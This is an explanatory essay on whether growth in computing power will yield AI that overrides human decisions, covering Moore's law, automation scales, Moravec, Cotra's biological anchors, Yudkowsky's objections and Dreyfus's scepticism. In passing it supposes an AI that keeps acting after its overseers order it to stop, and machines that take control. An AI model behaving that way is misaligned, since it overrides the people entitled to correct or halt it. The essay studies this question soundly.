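# Will growth in computing power let machines override human decisions?

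## What the forecast claims and the terms it uses

Since the 1950s, scientists and writers have forecast that computers will one day think and act without human supervision, and may overrule the people they work for. They usually base this forecast on the growth of computing power, meaning the number of arithmetic operations available to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. That growth has been so large and regular that some forecasters use it to predict when thinking machines will arrive.

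The forecast is a chain of four claims:

1. Computing power keeps growing.
2. More computing power yields more capable machines, which can do harder tasks and more kinds of them.
3. Capability yields autonomous judgement. Judgement means choosing well when the goal is loosely stated and no quick check shows whether the choice was right. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person choosing, approving or checking its steps.
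4. Machines with such judgement will override people: they will act against decisions that people have made, or prevent those decisions from taking effect.

Each claim could be true and the next one false. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% is arbitrary, but the calculation shows how a person can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion. The last claim can also come true without the third, since machines with no judgement already overrule people in some narrow settings.

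### Moore's law

The best-known evidence for the first claim is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a chip (or integrated circuit) is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors and their wiring. Gordon Moore headed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an American chip maker, when he published *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965).

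The article is mostly about cost. Putting more components on one chip spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past a certain point so many chips come out faulty that the cost of each component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore estimated that this number was doubling every year and saw no reason why the rate should change much for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975. The line he extended ran through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

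A forecast that rests on exponential growth is very sensitive to the doubling time. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so 50 components become 51,200. (Moore's figure of 65,000 fits a starting point of about 64.) This growth takes ten years if the quantity doubles every year, but twenty if it doubles every two years, and the first ten of those twenty years bring only a 32-fold increase.

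Moore changed his doubling time within a decade. By then he was at Intel, the chip company he had co-founded, and the yearly doubling had held. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth into its causes. The number of components on the most complex chips should have risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He thought this last source could give only another factor of four while the other two continued as before, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the 1970s. The two-year doubling is the version in general use, and Intel's *Press Kit* adds that the cost should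 hardly rise. The often-quoted figure of 18 months is in neither of Moore's papers.

The slower rate held up well. According to Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law,' guiding chip design*, a company unveiled a chip with 4 trillion transistors in 2024. Starting from 65,000 in 1975, that is nearly 26 doublings in 49 years, or one every 1.9 years. The comparison somewhat overstates the trend, because the 2024 chip is about the size of a dinner plate.

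Moore's law thus records what manufacturers managed to build at an acceptable price, and it already slowed once when one source of improvement ran low. It is evidence only for the first claim. In his 1965 article, Moore predicted home computers and automatic controls for cars, but he made no prediction about machines that think. The law also does not measure the computing power behind today's AI, which has grown much faster than transistor counts because developers also buy more chips.

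### Levels and stages of automation

Transistor counts don't measure how much a machine decides. Engineers have had a rough measure of that since 1978, which came from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The study examined how people steer remote-controlled vehicles that search for, recover and handle objects under water. Deep diving was dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot that did the work alone, so the problem was how to divide the job between an operator on the surface and a computer.

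Their scale has ten levels. Most later writers take its wording from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase it runs:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
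| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Suppose a baker asks a bank for $20,000 to buy an oven. At level 1, a loan officer reads the bakery's accounts, works out whether it can meet the repayments, decides whether to lend, and sends the money. At level 5, a program recommends the loan and transfers the money if the officer approves. At level 10, the program grants or refuses the loan by itself, and the officer cannot affect the decision.

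The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than its size on the scale suggests. If the officer is away, a level 5 program does nothing, while a level 6 program pays once the time limit passes. From level 7 upwards, the program has already paid before the officer hears about it, and the levels differ mainly in what the officer is told. Because the scale describes formal arrangements, an officer who approves two hundred recommendations a day without reading them still counts as level 5, although the arrangement works somewhere near level 8.

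A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The bank might fully automate collecting the baker's accounts, estimating the risk of default, and making the payment, but keep the lending decision at level 4. "A computer handles the loans" could refer to any of these stages, and the forecast is chiefly about the third. The stages also affect one another. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A loan officer who no longer reads accounts has less information for judging a recommendation that looks wrong.

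Newer scales apply the same idea to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, traces how such scales developed from the undersea scale through the levels of driving automation. It uses the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which are defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the highest level of autonomy, observer.

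### Ability, permission and override

The forecast conflates being able to decide well, being allowed to decide, and deciding against a person's will. These scales help to separate the three.

The lending program shows ability if most of its borrowers repay and it turns away few people who would have repaid. The bank needs years to learn whether its borrowers repay, and it may never learn how many rejected applicants would have, because they never got a loan. Lending is a fair example of judgement in that the feedback is late and incomplete.

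The bank decides how much permission to give the program. It can run the same program at level 4 or level 10 without changing how well the program predicts who will repay. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes autonomy as a "design decision" that developers can vary without changing the underlying model. Other researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the criteria that researchers use for such systems, Morris and colleagues suggested in 2023 that higher levels of autonomy become possible as capability advances. These positions are compatible, since a bank has more reason to trust a better program, but somebody at the bank still has to change the setting.

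Mixing ability with permission makes evidence hard to interpret. The survey describes a single scale on which a fully autonomous system performs all tasks without oversight or control. A system can therefore fall short of full autonomy because it lacks the ability to do every task or because people don't permit it to work without oversight. The survey also observes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, but this alone does not show whether the agents lack the ability or people have chosen to keep overseeing them.

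The meaning of "override" also depends on whose decision the machine acts against. If the bank sets its program to level 10 and the loan officer objects to the baker's loan, the program makes the loan anyway. It has overruled the officer, but on the bank's instructions. People are alarmed by a different case, in which the directors order the program to stop lending and it continues. Nobody gave it the power to do that, and it could do so even if it were a poor judge of loans.

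"Override" also has an everyday use in which a person overrides a machine. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses the word this way in its scale, where a level 4 agent acts with continuous autonomy but a human can override it, and a level 5 agent has full autonomy in all conditions. The ability to override a machine is part of human oversight, the arrangements by which people can watch, correct or stop a system. A machine that nobody can stop does not overrule anyone until someone tries to stop it and it carries on.

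### The argument in late 2026

In September 2026, a group of heads of government issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (frontier models are the most capable ones). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, responded with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026). The title refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement.

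On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He said this was urgent because recursive self-improvement was approaching. He cited more cautious advice from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The US president, Donald Trump, had dismissed international guardrails in September, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The two leaders disagree about who should control AI, and Trump's remark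 assumes that someone can.

Much of the press discussion is about whether people will choose to give control to machines, rather than lose it as Burnham warns. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, published in TIME, Marshall (2026) wrote that key decisions across global society "could be transferred from humans to machines". The heads of two leading AI companies have rejected such a transfer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called handing government over to AI "a bad idea", and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover "a terrible idea". In *Are We At Risk Of Letting AI Make Decisions?*, Mousicos (2026) collected both remarks and contrasted them with the companies' continued work on systems that need less and less supervision. What the two men say they want is weak evidence of what their companies and customers will do when a machine decides faster and more cheaply than a person.

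Three views of the forecast differ over which of its four claims they accept. The first view accepts them all. It expects computing power to keep growing, judgement to come with it, and machines that judge for themselves to act at some point against people's decisions. The second view rejects the third claim, because it holds that judgement needs something that more computing power does not supply. The last view disputes the fourth claim and holds that machines decide only what people hand over to them, however capable they become.

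## The case that growing computing power will produce machines that decide for themselves

The view that accepts all four claims is older than Moore's law. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, presented it to the '51 Society in Manchester. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, Turing (1951) argued that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip people, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, though he did not say when.

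Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Turing in the Second World War, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

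Much of Good's argument depends on his definition. Weighing a vague goal against uncertain consequences is an intellectual activity, so any machine that fits the definition has judgement, and Good did not need to argue for that separately. He did need to show that people could build the first such machine, which he thought would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, as well as computing power. His argument also requires each generation of machines to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. The explosion peters out if better designs get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

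### From the retina to the brain

Turning this argument into a date takes two numbers: how much computing power a mind needs, and how fast that much is becoming affordable. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, estimated both. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and roboticists had written vision programs that do similar work. The estimate has three steps:

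1. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. A million detections therefore take 100 million instructions, and ten images a second take 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
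3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, which is 100 trillion instructions per second.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec's article also gives neuron counts, about 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Scaling by those counts makes the brain only 1,000 times as large as the retina and lowers the estimate to 1 million MIPS. However, exponential growth limits how far such errors move the predicted date. A hundredfold error amounts to fewer than seven doublings, which take about seven years if computing power doubles every year and about thirteen if it doubles every two.

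Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, so he counted the result as support for his estimate. It is weak support, because nobody had measured that efficiency and one three-hundredth might have sounded just as plausible.

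Moravec reasoned that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what any person can do, so humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1998 an AI program typically had about 500 MIPS to run on, so reaching 100 million MIPS required a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Doubling every year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, would reach that level in about 2016. Doubling every 18 months, the pace he gave for the 1980s, would take until about 2024, and doubling every two years, the pace typical of the post-war decades, until 2033. Moravec expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s, and home computers with it before 2030.

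Moravec also explained why AI had made so little progress until then. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but the computers in AI laboratories stayed at about 1 MIPS, because grants shrank and more groups shared the money. He estimated that 1 MIPS is barely enough to match an insect. Once researchers' machines began doubling in power every year after 1990, programs started to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. In robot vision, he matched each ability to a level of power. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, at 100 MIPS it could follow a road, and at 1,000 MIPS it could form a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings. If Moravec was right, the early failures are weak evidence about whether computing power leads to intelligence, because AI researchers did not get the extra computing power during those thirty years.

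Moravec pictured the growth of computing as a flood rising over a landscape of human skills. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about half a century, when machines would converse as intelligently as any human on any subject. On this view, growing computing power also gives machines judgement, but later than simpler skills. The metaphor doesn't cover machines overruling people.

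### Kurzweil's dates and Sutton's lesson

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, brought forecasts based on computing power to a large audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, later became a sharp critic of this method. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) reports that Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 20 quadrillion operations per second and that $1,000 would buy this in 2023. Kurzweil also projected that $1,000 would buy ten billion times the computing power of a brain by 2049, and that one cent would buy as much by 2059.

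Kurzweil's requirement is 200 times Moravec's, yet both men expected machines to reach it in the 2020s, because Kurzweil expected faster growth. His figures imply a doubling about every nine months between 2023 and 2049. Yudkowsky recalls asking him, around 2004, why the curve should continue unchanged for decades after machines had matched people. Machines that think thousands of times faster than humans could do thousands of years' worth of thinking about better chips, which ought to bend the curve sharply upwards. Kurzweil replied that such research was what would keep the curve on track. His argument is in tension with Good's, because if Good was right about machines that design machines, nobody can predict the years after their arrival by extending a trend that humans produced.

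These calculations don't explain why more computing power should make a program more capable. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it), gave the best-known answer in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton found the same pattern repeated across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while. Then a general method that can use more computing power outperforms that program by a wide margin. Sutton singled out two such methods, search and learning. He called the lesson bitter because researchers want their own insights to matter.

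Chess illustrates the lesson. Deep Blue used raw speed to look about fourteen half-moves ahead. As Moravec noted, its builders did not design it to think like a human or form abstract strategies. Computer chess had risen from the lowest human level to the highest in forty years, through a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that programs could explore.

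Sutton's argument applies only once somebody has found a method that keeps improving as it gets more computing power. Such methods were scarce until recently. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how viewers would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models. Researchers then had no standard way to get a better answer by spending the same computing power on one larger model. Sutton's argument is therefore a strong reason to expect computing power to matter in the long run, but it is little help in predicting when.

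### Biological anchors

Moravec estimated the cost of a computer that could run a mind, but his date doesn't account for the cost of the computing needed to produce that mind. He expected large computers at the factory to do this work by learning from huge sets of examples, under careful human supervision, and to copy the results into many robots. In modern AI, a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

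In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI), which she associated with a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She assumed that TAI would be a neural network, a program with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes on examples.

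An anchor is an amount of computation that living things have used for something comparable. Cotra used it as a first guess at how much computation training would take with 2020 methods, then adjusted it. Her lowest anchor is a human lifetime. She put the brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) and the time from birth to peak productivity at a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which gives 10²⁴ operations. She raised this a thousandfold, partly because neural networks need far more examples than children do, and partly because evolution may have given babies useful expectations about faces, objects and language.

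Her highest anchor is evolution. Animals have had neurons for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, and all their nervous systems together performed about 10²⁵ operations per second. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for much of that because they are so numerous. Multiplying the two figures gives 10⁴¹ operations. An engineer who needed that many would be no more efficient than natural selection.

Between these lie four anchors based on a network somewhat more powerful than a brain, running at about 10¹⁶ operations per second. For these Cotra multiplied three quantities:

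training operations = operations per second × seconds of experience per lesson × number of lessons

The number of lessons grows with the number of parameters, which is far smaller for the anchor based on the human genome than for the other three. The number of seconds per lesson, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is roughly how long the network must act before it can learn whether it acted well. A customer-service call gives this feedback within minutes, but learning how to acquire a new skill might take months or years per lesson. The horizon, which Cotra named as her biggest source of uncertainty, greatly affects how much computation training requires. In Yudkowsky's summary of her central figures, training takes about 10¹³ lessons. This requires 10²⁹ operations if each lesson lasts a second, and about 3 × 10³⁶, thirty million times as many, if each lasts a year.

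Cotra's model also uses the horizon to account for judgement. In her terms, choosing well when the result can't be checked quickly is a task with a long horizon. It is the same kind of task as one with a short horizon, but learning it takes more computing power. This may be the most precise version anyone has given of the claim that more computing power produces judgement, and it includes an estimate of how much is needed.

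Cotra then gave each anchor a probability of being about right:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation of one brain up to age 32 | 5% |
| Network, short horizon | Feedback comes within seconds or minutes; about 10³¹ operations | 20% |
| Genome | The network has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
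| Network, medium horizon | Feedback comes within hours or days | 30% |
| Network, long horizon | Feedback comes after months or years; about 10³⁸ operations | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes about as much computation as all animal brains have ever done | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than the evolution anchor | 10% |

She also ruled out any requirement below 10²³ operations, the amount used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 game-playing program, and lowered the probability of anything up to 10²⁷. She argued that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least one with a massive effect on the economy.

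*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* lists the three other forecasts Cotra needed to turn an amount of computing into a date: how far the price of computing will fall, how much algorithms will improve, and how much a company or government will pay for one training run. The largest language model of 2020, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ operations. A transformative model would need about 10¹² times as many, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which puts the combined growth that Cotra expected from the three factors at 3.6 times a year. At that rate, training runs would reach the required size in about 22 years, or by 2042. Cotra's median date was later because she expected spending to level off at about 1% of the leading economy's output, after which further growth could come only from cheaper chips and better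 algorithms.

*Biological Anchors*, an earlier post on the same blog, reports that the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The 2100 figure is well below 100% partly because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not come this century if even the evolution anchor was too low.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky expects engineers to build machines with general intelligence, which he thinks is possible in principle because human brains produce it. But he objects to using biology to predict when they will succeed. His essay is written as an imaginary argument with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

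Yudkowsky splits the timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level AI, into three factors. The first is how much computing power is available, which forecasters can plot on a graph. The second is how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to plot. The third is how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge, which nobody knows much about. Moravec had a good graph of computing power but no graph of knowledge or of how much computing power it saves, so Yudkowsky thinks Moravec had no basis for predicting a date.

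Yudkowsky compares predicting AGI from the brain's computation to predicting it from the brain's power use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI would arrive once engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. They also use computation in different ways, and comparing them on that basis seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, while a chip can do billions of things one after another. Someone who knew exactly how to build a mind could do it with fewer operations than a brain uses, while someone without that knowledge might fail however many operations were available.

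Cotra had allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for training every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption against the past. At that rate, methods became around fifty times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so a researcher using 2006 methods should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with fifty times its computing power. He did not believe this, because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. In his view, progress consists of changes of method, which cannot be represented as a steady fall in the computing power the old method needs.

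Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the report on narrower grounds. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he values the anchors as limits on the date. If a brute-force route would work by the 2050s or so, a cleverer one could only bring the date forward. He found the method useful even though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of it.

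This is the main point of dispute, because a bound holds only if the brute-force route works at all. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. He suspected that a scaled-up version of the GPT design, trained with the techniques of 2021, would level off not far beyond GPT-3 and behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". His imaginary opponents then object that he can't hold both that the estimate carries no information and that it is predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes some of this. He thinks the method gives very little information about dates, and he has other grounds for expecting AGI sooner than Cotra did.

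He also cites the writer Charles Platt's joke that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was about thirty years out, which is a fair reason for suspicion but doesn't identify a mistake in her calculation.

### How the forecasts fared

Several of these dates have now passed. The table includes two other forecasts that Yudkowsky recounts, one by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and one that Yudkowsky made as a teenager. The entry for Good relies on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records predictions about superintelligence.

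| Forecast | What was due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not by 2000 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer with 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010, and strong AI with it | The computer arrived in 2008; strong AI did not |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Wrong, though his wider range runs to 2030 |
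| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion instructions per second in home computers before 2030 | About right |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | AI that improves itself beyond human level, most realistically in 2020 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 20 quadrillion operations per second for $1,000 in 2023 | Wrong |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI: 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 | Not yet due |

In 2023, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card, sold for about $1,600. It performs about 80 trillion operations per second at ordinary precision, which is close to Moravec's forecast for home computers but only about 1/250 of Kurzweil's. The card runs faster with less precise arithmetic, but still falls short of Kurzweil's figure.

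Moravec's record is the most instructive because his hardware forecasts were good. Computers as powerful as his 1988 estimate for a brain existed twenty years later, but none of them thought. Yudkowsky's objection predicts this, since nobody yet knew how to use the power. Judging Moravec by the 2010 date is slightly harsh, because he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had expected 10 trillion operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. By those later dates, he was far less wrong.

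Since 2020 the evidence has shifted towards Cotra's view. Networks kept improving as companies trained them with more computing power, and they did not level off where Yudkowsky had suspected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds only one bend in the trend since Cotra's forecast, around 2024, when developers began to let models use more computing power while working on an answer. This counts a little in Yudkowsky's favour, because he had predicted a limit for the training techniques of 2021, and later gains came partly from new ones. Either way, machines can now do more of the tasks that Moravec pictured as foothills. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent results hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check.

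Yet Cotra's date now looks too late because she underestimated progress in algorithms, the factor that Yudkowsky had stressed. The retrospective finds that she came close on spending and on the price of computing. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part. She relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because she thought progress towards it would be harder.

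With the correction, effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6, and the trillionfold gap closes in about 12 years instead of 22. John Crox made a similar correction to Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, and its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The correction also weakens Yudkowsky's test against the past. If algorithms had improved threefold every year since 2006, they would have become about 14 million times as efficient by 2021. It is much harder to dismiss a claim that 2006 methods could match 2021 systems if given 14 million times the computing power.

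Transformative AI has not arrived, so the view that Cotra's forecast was too late is itself a forecaster's judgement. The retrospective compares her date of 2052 with current opinion, and other forecasts have also moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. These models share most of Cotra's assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky was right that method determines the date. But methods have so far improved steadily enough for forecasters to measure the rate of improvement, which he had not expected, and the forecast now depends heavily on that rate continuing.

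## The case that judgement needs more than computing power

Sceptics of the forecast mostly accept that computing power keeps growing and that faster computers can do more, but they deny that judgement comes with the extra speed. Some have argued that no digital computer could ever have judgement. Others hold only that it depends on ideas nobody has had yet, or on experience that a machine cannot collect quickly. Events have weakened the claim that digital computers could never have judgement, while the claim about experience has held up much better.

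### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

The best-known sceptic, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, examined the promises of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. By 1965, chess programs still played badly. The one Simon wrote with two colleagues lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus found the same pattern of quick success followed by a long stall in problem solving, in pattern recognition and in translation, on which five government agencies had spent about $16 million.

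AI programs of that time worked from facts and rules that a programmer had written down. Dreyfus argued that nobody can write down everyday judgement in this way, and gave betting on horses as an example. A program could weigh each horse's age, jockey and past results, and might even do better than an average tipster. But a race can also turn on something unusual, such as the horse's allergy to a plant or a quarrel between its jockey and its owner. A program would never finish checking every such fact, but if it left them out, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race. A person keeps such possibilities at the edge of attention and notices when one matters.

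Dreyfus argued that using a second program to pick out the relevant facts for the first does not remove the difficulty, because the second program has it too and needs a third, and so on, until a person says what is relevant. He added that people often discover what they want only while solving the problem. A couple looking for a house may learn what they care about from the houses they turn down, so they could not have given a computer the goal at the start.

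Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas and judged what digital computers could do in each:

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Within reach | Routine |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, basic logic | Within reach | Routine |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, go, hard theorems | Within reach only to a small extent | Machines beat the best players and settle open conjectures |
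| Everyday, informal activity | Natural language, riddles, distorted patterns | Out of reach | Machines translate and converse well; work with vague goals is uneven |

AI researchers did not take Dreyfus's criticism well. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of reviving an old game of inventing curious arguments about AI, and in 1967 a chess program from MIT beat him. Dreyfus's position suffered larger defeats decades later, from neural networks. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, revisited the four fields that Dreyfus had described as stalled and judged that neural networks outperformed people in all of them except problem solving. This year's results in mathematics make that exception look much weaker.

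Dreyfus wrongly assumed that a digital computer can use only what a programmer has made explicit. A neural network runs on a digital computer and does exact arithmetic at every step, but it learns from examples which facts about jockeys matter, so nobody has to list them. Dreyfus was right about the programs of 1965, though, and that is still a fair point against the forecast. Those programs would have failed on today's computers too, and researchers had to change the method before the extra computing power was much use.

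In the 1980s Dreyfus and his brother Stuart cautiously welcomed early neural networks. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they suggested that common sense consists of recognising whole patterns. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years learns how they behave without any theory of them. But the brothers doubted that networks would achieve much, because any set of examples fits many different generalisations, and a network has to choose the one that people would find sensible in the circumstances. They thought it might need human desires and emotions to do so, and a body that can get hurt.

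Language models have no such body, yet they generalise well enough to summarise a contract or explain a joke, probably because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which reflects what people find relevant. That answers much of the brothers' objection, but the models may generalise less well to situations that few people have written about.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, who expected cheap humanlike machines in the 2020s, also made an observation that sceptics often cite. Moravec's paradox is that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and the reverse. Computers could play respectable chess long before they could pick up the pieces as deftly as a small child. The usual explanation is that animals have evolved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years. These skills take a great deal of computation, but people don't notice it because they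 see and move without effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people are slow at it.

Moravec's paradox is a good reason not to rank tasks by how clever a person must be to do them, but it does little to show that computing power won't be enough. Moravec himself concluded nearly the opposite. He expected the skills that people find effortless to be the last that machines acquire, because those skills need the most computing.

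He has been partly right so far. Neural networks now recognise faces and speech, which the paradox classed as hard for machines, but progress on physical work still lags. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough by 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed. At the time of that report, AI had already solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It is unclear whether judgement is one of the tasks that are hard for machines. Many people read a colleague's mood or sense that a plan is going wrong without apparent effort, which suggests that these tasks may be hard to automate.

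### The record of failed forecasts

Simon was still confident in 1965, when he predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, wrote in a 1967 textbook that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. By 1982, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, he was telling a reporter that AI was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

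Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how funders lost patience with such promises and brought on "AI winters", periods when money for the field was scarce. The United States cut funding after a critical report in 1966, and Britain did so after another in 1973. These cuts make the slow progress of those decades harder to interpret. Moravec blamed it on laboratories being unable to afford better computers, and the broken promises were one reason they couldn't.

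A few famous failures might be unrepresentative, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. The waiting times were more regular. In 34 of the 95 cases (36%), the forecaster expected AI 16 to 25 years after making the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

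Predicting AI in about twenty years is convenient for a forecaster because it is soon enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that few people will check. The data cannot show that anyone reasoned this way. They do count against another unflattering theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

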